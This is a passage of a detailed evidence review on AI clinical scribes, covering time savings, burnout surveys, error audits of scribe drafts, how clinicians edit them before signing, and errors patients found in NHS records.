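A scribe replaces writing with reading and correcting, so a fair measure of the time it saves has to include the time spent on both. Record-system logs capture only part of the reading and correcting. They count corrections made in the notes section of the record as time in notes, but they don't include time spent reading the draft or transcript in the scribe's own app. If a clinician opens the medication list to confirm a dose, the logs record that time under a different activity.

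Total record-system time is a useful cross-check because it includes that other activity. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, it fell by 13 minutes, while documentation time fell by 16. The researchers suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, including reviewing documentation for accuracy. If so, 13 minutes is the better estimate of the net saving, and time spent in a separate app might reduce it further.

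Direct observation avoids most of these problems. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) had an observer time 12 Dutch GPs through 535 consultations, first without a scribe and then with one called Juvoly QuickConsult. Documentation time, which included waiting for the summary, pasting it into the record, reading it and editing it, fell by 42.7 seconds per consultation (95% confidence interval 30.8 to 56.3). Over 25 patients, that would be about 18 minutes. The GPs saved this time even though they corrected nearly every summary. However, the study had no control group, and all the GPs were interested in using a scribe.

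The consultations themselves did not get clearly shorter. The average length fell by about a minute, but the interval ranged from a 132-second decrease to a one-second increase. The researchers think GPs may have spent the saved time on taking the patient's history or explaining the treatment. A few GPs said they used to type while the patient undressed for the examination, and now they just waited. Removing typing that clinicians already fit into idle moments saves them little time.

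A hospital in Singapore got similar results with a scribe it had built itself. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without, a fall of 15%. Total time per patient, including preparation and paperwork, was 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

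Clinicians' own estimates of the time they save are less reliable. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot at a medical group in Hawaii, where most users said they saved hours each week on after-hours record work. The logs showed users spending 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures measure different things, but the logs covered only heavy users, who should have saved the most.

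| Study | Scribe and dates | Change in note time | Does it count review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | DAX Copilot and Nabla, November 2024 to January 2025 | 9.5% less with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | Only in the record system |
| Consultant360, on the Wisconsin trial | Abridge, August 2024 to March 2025 | 22 minutes less a day | Probably only in the record system |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Ambience, DAX Copilot and Abridge, June 2023 to August 2025 | 16 minutes less per eight scheduled hours | Only in the record system |
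| *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* | Abridge, December 2024 to February 2025 | 13.6 minutes less a day (heavy users) | Only in the record system |
| van Linschoten and colleagues | Juvoly QuickConsult, December 2024 to July 2025 | 43 seconds less per consultation | Yes, as well as waiting and pasting |
| Tan | In-house tool, December 2024 to May 2025 | 48 seconds less per consultation | Probably, since observers timed the work |

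None of these measures shows how carefully clinicians check the AI's notes, so an unknown part of the average saving may come from clinicians checking less than their employers expect.

### Why do clinicians report more relief than the logs show?

The largest improvements come from surveys of people who had just started using a scribe. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, reports in *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore 'Joy' in Medicine* that the share of users with burnout was 21.2 percentage points lower after 84 days. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the share of users who felt good about documentation was 30.7 points higher after 60 days. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among clinic staff at six American health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days.

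Only the Boston and Atlanta surveys had very low final response rates. In Boston, about 190 of the 873 clinicians in the pilot answered at 84 days. If clinicians who were burnt out or had given up on the scribe were less likely to fill in another questionnaire, the measured burnout rate would have fallen even if nobody felt better.

The way researchers count burnout can also make an improvement look bigger than it is. They typically classify everyone who scores above some cut-off as burnt out. If many clinicians are just above the cut-off, a small improvement in each person's score sharply reduces the percentage classified as burnt out.

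The randomised trials also found relief, so self-selection doesn't explain everything. In the UCLA trial, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with usual care. Task load fell by 39.9 and 31.7 points on a 400-point scale. The intervals for Nabla just include no effect. UCLA Health puts the improvement in overall burnout scores at about 7% for both products. That is modest compared with the pilot surveys, but it comes from a comparison with similar doctors who had no scribe.

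Doctors in the DAX group saved little or no time on their notes, yet they reported at least as much relief as the Nabla group, so time savings can't be the main source of their relief. Rebecca Mishuris, a senior author on both the Boston survey and the five-system study, has come to a similar view. When the survey came out, she said there was "literally no other intervention in our field that impacts burnout to this extent". After the five-system results, she said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the modest time savings were unlikely to account fully for the change in burnout.

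One explanation is that correcting a draft takes less mental effort than writing a note, even when it takes as long. Some of the Dutch GPs said this. A doctor who writes her notes at the end of the day has to remember the details of each patient until then, but she doesn't have to if a draft appears straight after the visit. Mass General Brigham cites evidence that anticipating unfinished notes contributes to burnout, and logs don't measure that dread.

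Another explanation is that clinicians enjoy their consultations more when they can look at the patient. In Tan's study, eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1% of the consultation, and 27 of 39 patients agreed that the doctor focused on them more. The Dutch patients' questionnaires showed no change, but most of those GPs had barely typed during consultations before, so the scribe probably freed little of their attention. Patients' views are still scarce compared with clinicians', though ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, an entry in a public register of studies, describes a planned analysis of how patients in the UCLA trial rated their doctors' communication.

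Doctors' expectations may also explain the relief. Doctors inevitably know whether they have a scribe, and those in these trials had signed up hoping to get one. Those who got it may have rated their work more kindly, and those who didn't may have been disappointed. This would also produce relief without saved time, so we can't use the DAX result to tell it apart from lower mental effort. In the interviews, the same GPs complained freely about missing information and botched examination sections, so going along with others' enthusiasm is unlikely to explain all of the relief.

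Users in the Hawaii pilot said the work of writing notes had become lighter, but the distribution of burnout symptoms did not change significantly. Burnout has many causes besides documentation, and the three-month pilot may have been too short or small to detect a modest effect.

Pooling the studies doesn't settle how much time and strain AI scribes save. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, puts the reduction in documentation time at 0.24 of the normal spread between clinicians, with an interval from a large reduction (1.10) to a sizeable increase (0.61). For burnout, the range of effects expected in a new setting includes no effect. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a more favourable meta-analysis, in which documentation workload fell by 0.71 (0.49 to 0.93) across 14 studies. Workload is broader than time, which may account for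 some of the difference. The 14 studies were also generally of low quality, and their results differed considerably.

### Would today's scribes do better?

Both main trials had ended by March 2025, and the logs in the five-system study stop in August 2025. The Singapore tool in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Suppliers have also kept changing their products. The trials are therefore good evidence about the scribes of early 2025 and weaker evidence about those hospitals are buying at the end of 2026.

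Better drafts should need fewer corrections, and a few of the Dutch GPs said that more accurate summaries would save them more time. But clinicians have to read every draft carefully to find out whether it is good. Unless they start checking less, reading time limits how much time a better model can save, and longer notes would take longer to read. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study published this autumn that still found only a modest reduction in documentation time. The Dutch notes also got longer, and their treatment plan section grew by 57%.

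Experience with the tool might matter more. The Dutch GPs seemed to save about one more second with each further consultation, though this could have been chance. The researchers observed them for only two days with the scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues' most reliable estimates cover up to five months after a clinician got access. Nobody has yet shown convincingly whether the savings grow after that or shrink as the novelty wears off.

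Most of this evidence comes from outpatient clinics, and much of it from the United States, where clinicians also have to justify the bill in their notes. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026), a before-and-after study of hospital care at several sites, reports a lower documentation burden. Like the other studies without a control group, it can't separate the effect of the scribe from changes that would have happened anyway.

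England should have better evidence soon. A team that includes researchers from the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, first reviewed the existing studies. Many reported that staff felt they saved time, but few examined what staff did with that time. In *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*, Morris, Shand and colleagues (2026) describe the next stage, which will cover four NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and mental health services. They will use record-system time stamps to measure documentation time in outpatient clinics, mental health services and emergency departments, and will interview up to 36 staff. They can't randomise, so they plan to compare consultations with and without a scribe, or the same services before and after its introduction. They won't assess whether the notes are accurate. They expect to publish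 in February 2027.

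## What do the drafts get wrong?

In the most detailed recent audit of AI scribes, nearly a third of the drafts contained a significant error, such as a wrong dose, an invented allergy or a missing diagnosis. That count used a strict definition of error, and under a looser one, nearly every draft in a sample of the same notes had something to correct. Other audits also find frequent errors, but their rates are hard to compare because they depend heavily on who counts and what they count as an error.

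### How the audit worked

Fox and colleagues used recordings and scripts instead of live clinics so that they could run identical consultations through competing products. Of their 142 consultations, 57 were UK general practice recordings in which actors played the patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. Three commercial scribes turned these into 565 notes in June and August 2026. Scribe A produced each note in two formats, so it accounts for half of the total.

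Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, then searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors. The model also rated each candidate's importance, and the researchers dropped those it rated low, which left 5,898.

Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared each remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. The researchers told them to reject any candidate if they could defend doing so at all. If the two disagreed, a third model decided. 618 candidates survived, about one in ten. Different searches sometimes found the same mistake, and the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

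At least one finding survived in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 43.4% among notes of the UK recordings. The researchers had planted traps in 30 of their own scenarios, but only 18.3% of those notes contained a finding, so the traps did not inflate the overall rate. The true rate by this standard may well be higher, because the count leaves out errors the searches missed, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates the importance filter removed.

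Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing the AI reviewers' verdicts. A physician author agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12, which suggests few false alarms. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The AI reviewers may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error. We can't tell which from this check, because the two clinicians together dismissed only one of 46 items.

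### The most common errors

The six largest groups account for about 60% of the findings.

| Error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medication wrong or missing | 111 | The doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at a time, and the note halved the dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Diagnosis missing | 53 | The doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave only the advice |
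| Vague timing turned into an exact date | 44 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
| Examination invented for a remote consultation | 42 | A patient's account of symptoms became the doctor's observations |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing that the patient still had to book became one done in clinic that day |

Some of these errors could change treatment. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. An AI grader rated 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect treatment or safety. But earlier filters had removed most minor errors, so the proportion would be much lower among all errors in the drafts.

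All the missing diagnoses came from Scribe A, in both of its formats, so this error probably reflects how the product organises its notes. The other errors were more widespread. A scribe may also record a decision that the speaker has already changed. In one consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two of the products recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

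None of the scribes could use a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%). A scribe connected to a record might therefore do better than the headline figure, but the record would not stop it from filling other gaps. The aspirin allergy, like "Gemzar", came from an inaudible word. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes left such gaps blank or flagged them.

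Scribes can also make wrong inferences from words they recognized correctly. Rebecca Andrews, an American physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, had a patient who said she could try eating more meat for protein. The scribe recorded her as a vegetarian.

### How the counting standard changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues tested how much their strict instruction affected the results. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the same notes again, with the same transcripts and 1,295 candidate errors, but told it to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. Claude upheld 79.0% of the candidates under this lenient instruction, compared with 9.3% under the strict one. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

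The choice of reviewer also mattered, but less. Following the strict instruction alone, GPT-5.5 upheld 17.8% of the candidates and found an error in 54.8% of the notes. If the researchers had relied on that model, they might have reported errors in over half of the notes instead of a third.

Neither standard gives the true error rate. The strict count is useful as a minimum that a supplier would struggle to dispute. The lenient count is a better guide to how often a clinician will need to edit a draft. It fits what van Linschoten and colleagues heard from the Dutch GPs they interviewed, who had to adjust nearly every summary.

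Fox and colleagues cite one supplier's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have applied a more lenient standard or missed errors. NHS England requires organisations to obtain a supplier's error rate before adopting an AI scribe but doesn't set a method for calculating it, so hospitals comparing products need to know how each supplier counted errors.

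Studies also report errors in different units. Fox and colleagues report the share of notes with an error, whereas Anderson and colleagues found that scribes omitted or misreported 26.3% of the key facts in their test cases. Asgari and colleagues found invented content in only 1.47% of sentences, but if those sentences were spread randomly across notes, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

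The safest way to compare products is to use one method on the same consultations, but even that may not show which is better. The share of candidates that strict reviewers upheld was 4.5 times as large for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped places. The researchers decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A received transcripts while the other two worked from audio.

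### Are most errors omissions?

In earlier audits, most errors were omissions. They made up 76.3% in Anderson and colleagues' test of five scribes and 83.8% in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, which tested seven scribes on eight consultations performed by actors. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, found 83% for one product and 54% for another. In Fox and colleagues' audit, omissions were only 23.1% of the findings.

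Strict reviewing explains part of the difference. The AI reviewers upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for invented content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. Leaving a fact out of a summary is easier to defend than making one up. The reviewers also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even under the wrong heading.

But the share of omissions was only 28.2% under the lenient instruction, so the way researchers look for errors probably matters as well. Anderson and colleagues graded each note against a list of facts it should contain. This method finds omissions well, but it may miss invented statements about anything not on the list.

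The results are closer if we count notes instead of errors. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rating their own drafts found omissions in 18%.

Omissions are usually less serious than other errors, but they are so common that they can still cause most of the harm. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, four doctors rated the severity of each error. They rated 18.8% of invented statements and 5.3% of omissions as high severity, but omissions made up 60% of all high-severity errors.

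Anderson and colleagues found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate or severe harm. Two of the five scribes they tested left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The only error they thought could be fatal involved a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor ordered immediate admission and a specific antibiotic, but the scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. This scribe was the only free product in the study, and it got 46.1% of the key facts wrong or left them out, compared with 16.7% to 23.3% for the paid products.

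It is hard for clinicians to learn where to expect mistakes. All five scribes got the same fact right only 35.8% of the time, so experience with one product may not help them predict another's errors. Errors also varied by consultation. The seven scribes in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* made a median of no errors in a consultation about a headache, where the doctor was sure of the diagnosis, and five in one about a rash, where the doctor was unsure.

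These two audits tested products from August 2024 to February 2025, so current scribes may make fewer errors. Fox and colleagues' much more recent audit still found serious errors, but its methods differ too much from those of the earlier audits to show how much the products have improved.

### Do clinicians write better notes?

Clinicians' own notes also contain errors, with an average of at least one error and four omissions per note by some estimates. Fox and colleagues' audit did not include human-written notes, so it can't show whether scribes make records more or less accurate.

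The largest direct comparison comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Reddy and colleagues gave 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Raters who did not know who had written each note scored it for accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and other qualities. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the clinicians' notes scored higher on every visit. The AI notes were especially weak on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

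The clinicians in this study may have had an easier job than usual, because they worked from a recording outside a real clinic, while doctors often write notes with the next patient waiting. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared AI notes with clinicians' ordinary notes from the same 18 outpatient appointments and found the opposite, with the AI notes averaging 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate (4.83 out of 5, against 4.67) but less thorough (3.94, against 4.56). Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but ordinary notes are the more relevant comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe.

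Quality scores are also a rough measure. Both studies used versions of the same questionnaire, and Fox and colleagues cite research on 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note barely agreed (a correlation of 0.07). Six people rated each note in the veterans' study, which should average out some of the disagreement. A high score also doesn't rule out a dangerous error.

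Palm and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The reviewers still preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39% of the time. All the authors had ties to the supplier, which gives them a reason to favour the product, though the result on invented content was unfavourable to it.

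Scribes probably invent more than clinicians do, but in a busy clinic they may also record more of what the patient said, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that their notes are worse.

### Accents, masks and noise

An AI scribe that works well on average can still write poor notes for some patients. In the veterans' study, the AI notes fell furthest behind the clinicians' notes for a visit about back pain with background noise. According to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The clinicians heard the same recording, so the conversation was intelligible. When the doctor and patient wore masks, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8.

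A heart failure visit with neither masks nor noise also had a gap, 38.4 to 32.8, so the masks may have made only a small difference. Each condition appeared in just one visit, so some of the effect may have come from the patient's medical problem. But other evidence supports the result for noise. In a test described in BMJ Future Health's *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (2025), adding noise noticeably increased errors, especially omissions.

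The evidence on accents is less clear. Two of the veterans' visits included accented speech, and in both, the difference between clinicians and scribes could have been due to chance. In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) also found no significant effect of accent on the total number of errors. But some clinicians in California told Guo and colleagues that accents caused mistakes.

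One possible explanation is that language models repair many speech recognition errors. In *Accents Still Confuse AI*, two speech recognition systems made significantly more errors with non-native English speakers, but passing the transcripts through GPT-4o restored the lost accuracy. This repair depends on guessing a plausible word, so it may fail when speech is very distorted. Draper and colleagues' scribe performed well with speech affected by a cleft palate but much less well with phonological impairment, in which a speaker regularly drops or replaces certain sounds.

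Drafts can have other errors when several people are in the room. The Dutch GPs found the summaries worse when more people took part or when patients switched between languages. In California, a nurse came into one consultation to discuss another patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe included the discussion in the note. Notes may also be worse for children. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The quality of the notes was similar for adults, but the AI's notes were worse for children.

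AI scribes can record interpreters' mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. One scribe repeated 11 of the errors in its notes, and another repeated 12. In one case, the patient said in Spanish that he did not hear well and had ringing in his ear, but the interpreter mentioned only the ringing. One scribe wrote that he had "no other hearing problems".

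The count depends on how the researchers classify such cases, and the totals fall to 9 and 11 if they treat unsupported denials as the scribe's own errors. A doctor who spoke no Spanish would probably have recorded many of the same errors, though the study had no human comparison. The scribes sometimes did better than such a doctor could. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one scribe still recorded it, presumably from the Spanish.

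### How an error spreads

An error matters more if other people rely on the note. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how a small mistake can compound as clinicians copy or summarise the note. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know the patient mentioned it. If the note gives a wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it. If the scribe leaves out the reason for a treatment, a later doctor may continue the treatment without knowing why it was given.

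Errors spread through medical records long before AI scribes existed. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated. Repetition can make an error look more credible. A doctor who finds the same false allergy in five notes may take them as five confirmations, even if clinicians copied it from a single draft, and the error could restrict the patient's treatment for years.

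Other AI tools may make this worse by summarising notes that already contain errors. A summary could repeat an invented allergy without showing that the allergy came from a scribe. Sorin and Klang give no figures for how often any of this happens. They want researchers to follow errors from the draft into later notes, referrals and AI summaries, and to check whether anyone corrects them and whether they affect care.

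## What do clinicians change before they sign, and what slips through?

Clinicians edit most AI drafts before signing them. Some edits correct errors, but in many others doctors shorten the text, add details that insurers require or tone down diagnoses that might turn out to be wrong. Patients have found errors in their records that clinicians missed, but studies of everyday practice don't show how many get through.

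### How much do doctors edit?

Taylor and colleagues studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The physicians created 7,545 notes with it and rated 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. They had no concerns about 68% of the rated drafts. In 19 of the 356 (5.3%), they found an error they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included advice to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not suggested, and another wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes.

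The physicians could only report errors they noticed. A doctor who misses an invented allergy when she signs a note would probably also miss it when she rates the draft, which may be one reason audits that use transcripts find significant errors in more notes. The ratings also covered only the drafts, so they don't show whether the physicians corrected the errors they found before signing.

The scribe's supplier measured editing separately, by counting the words that physicians added, deleted or replaced and dividing the total by the length of the final note. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of notes (143 of 960) unedited. Because of technical problems, the supplier had data on only those 960 individual notes, though the paper's abstract presents the figures as covering all the AI notes. Nearly all of the 960 came from family practice and internal medicine, so the 14.9% is a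 poor guide to other specialties.

A doctor may have read an unedited note carefully or not at all. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so they could have read every draft closely and still left far more than 15% unedited. If serious errors were as common among the 960 drafts as among the 356 that physicians rated, about 51 of the 960 would have contained one. None of those would be among the 143 unedited notes if the physicians caught every serious error, but several could be if they signed some notes unread.

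A note that a doctor has edited may still contain errors she never looked for, because she can add her examination findings without reading the rest of the draft. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per draft across 248 drafts and deleted nothing from at least half of them. Those drafts may have been incomplete but otherwise accurate, or the doctors may not have read them closely enough to find anything to delete.

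On average, individual California physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words. Heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean that the drafts were bad. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. They seem to have heavily edited drafts they considered free of errors, though the two sets of notes may not be the same.

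### What are the edits for?

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes at UCI Health, another Californian health system. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used one of two scribes. The researchers labelled 713 edited passages by content, and a passage could have more than one label. The table shows the most common labels, along with changes in certainty.

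| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | Deleted a statement that a brain-wave test had not been done |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "One pump" of an epilepsy drug became 500 mg |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "Epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | Added an earlier visit to a kidney specialist |
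| Social circumstances | 17.8% | Added "lives with spouse" |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "Due to" became "likely due to" |

These percentages are shares of edited passages, so they don't mean that clinicians changed the medication in 27.3% of notes. The sample also contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they leave drafts unchanged.

Only some of these edits correct errors. "One pump" of the epilepsy drug was almost certainly a mistake, but "epilepsy" was probably correct, just less specific than the neurologist wanted. The researchers describe many of the edits as revising "apparent" factual discrepancies. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because they had no recordings of the visits and did not check whether the original or the edited text was right.

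Guo's team also interviewed 30 clinicians at the same health system about why they edit. Making the note more professional or quicker to read was mentioned by 26, adding detail that their specialty needs by 25, and billing or legal requirements by 25. Only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. These counts don't show how much each reason matters to clinicians, and one clinician called accuracy "number one". The interviewers had shown them examples of each kind of edit, which probably prompted some of the answers. Still, the interviews suggest that clinicians would have plenty to edit even if the drafts contained no errors.

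Clinicians make some edits to follow medical convention. One doctor asks patients about black stools but wants the note to use the medical term and say that the patient "denies melena". Other edits are about money. An oncologist told Guo and colleagues that insurers expect a consent discussion to be written up in far more detail than anyone would use with a patient. The accuracy problems could be subtle. One specialist prescribes certain drugs for an overactive bladder, but the draft can suggest they were for recurrent urinary infections, for which they would be the wrong treatment.

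Edits that change how certain a note sounds are particularly hard to classify. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text in AI drafts, they added hedges more often than they removed them. Sometimes this restores a "possibly" that the doctor said and the draft left out. But one interviewed clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it. That edit may protect the doctor without making the note more accurate.

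Clinicians can also make a draft worse. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) searched drafts and final notes for 251 terms that can stigmatise patients. About 21% of the draft sections contained at least one, and the share was higher after clinicians edited them. The search didn't account for context, so some of the added terms may have been harmless. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the signed note as the correct answer when judging a draft.

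Companies and researchers who want to learn from edits have to separate those that most clinicians would make from those that reflect one clinician's preferences, as *Actionable Feedback* (2026) does for AI summaries of hospital stays. Adding a specialist consultation that the draft left out would presumably be the first kind of edit, and changing the style the second.

### How do clinicians edit replies to patients?

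Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, and warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much clinicians would edit AI-drafted replies, but no doctor in the study edited a draft before sending it. The researchers trained models on 144,000 conversations and took test messages from another 2,000. For each test message, a separate model compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by only 25% to 26%.

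Much of the mismatch was in the content of the messages. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies but only 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training. Proposals for tests or treatment appeared in 82% of those drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote in about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who reads the draft quickly could easily accept the dietary advice and not think to ask about pregnancy.

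Even so, the 25% figure probably overstates how much doctors would edit. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, estimated editing fell by 24%, about as much as with the best AI models. Clinicians write different replies to the same message, and the method counts these differences as edits. But a doctor who receives a sensible draft may send it even if she would have written something else.

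Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. When surgeons edited the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 (23.6%).

Some of the clinicians' changes corrected real errors. One draft said that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during the operation, and a surgeon corrected it because they do for some steps. Another told patients to fast for six hours, which is appropriate for a general anaesthetic but not for the local anaesthetic that most of these patients have.

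The surgeons also let through advice they disagreed with. One draft said that patients could wash their hair after a week. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but left it because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues treat this as automation bias, and another surgeon worried that the drafts could "manipulate our thinking". But surgeons disagree with each other about recovery times, so this surgeon may have reasonably accepted a different opinion. The study had no agreed answer that could show which explanation was right.

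The AI drafts that surgeons edited were safer overall than the answers they wrote from scratch. Colleagues who didn't know how each answer had been produced rated seven of the edited drafts as harmful, compared with 14 of the answers written from scratch. This is encouraging, but cataract surgery is a narrow subject and the surgeons did not need to look anything up in a patient's record.

### How long does review take?

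Sharma and colleagues also found that surgeons took an average of 27.9 seconds to answer when they had a draft to edit and 52.0 seconds when they wrote from scratch. Almost all of the time saved came from drafts that the surgeons left unchanged. When they edited a draft, they took 50.2 seconds, about as long as writing their own answer.

Based on these averages, the surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they didn't edit, which is enough time to read roughly 60 words, the typical length of a draft. The surgeons in this study therefore probably read the drafts they left unedited, although they knew that researchers were timing them.

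Consultation notes are longer, and few studies have measured how long clinicians spend reviewing them. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates the reading time for all 248 drafts at 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each, based on the number of words and an assumed reading speed. The estimate doesn't include the time a doctor needs to recall the visit or look up a dose. The Dutch study of GPs timed real consultations but did not measure review separately.

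In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some clinicians said that editing and proofreading sometimes offset the time the scribe saved. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that a draft reply has a substantial benefit only if doctors need to edit less than 30% of it. His team has not yet measured how long the editing takes.

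### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, began looking into AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. Its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that members of the public chose to send in. In several stories, a patient noticed an error that the health professional had missed.

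In the best-known case, an AI scribe dropped the word "null" from a patient's test result of "null demyelination", which meant no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The patient was then told they had demyelination. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes this and three other cases from the watchdog's warning. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another left out that the consultant wanted the patient to request more of their migraine medicine. In the last case, the scribe recorded that the doctor had advised staying on Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug.

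The Next Web describes the problem as real sentences that came out slightly wrong, rather than hallucination. That fits the missing "null", but the Prozac instruction sounds invented. All four errors would look normal in a medical note, so a clinician would have to remember the details of the case to notice them.

Patients can't be relied on to notice the errors clinicians miss. One person who found a wrong diagnosis in a summary was a healthcare professional, and was later told it was a typo. Someone without medical training might have believed the diagnosis.

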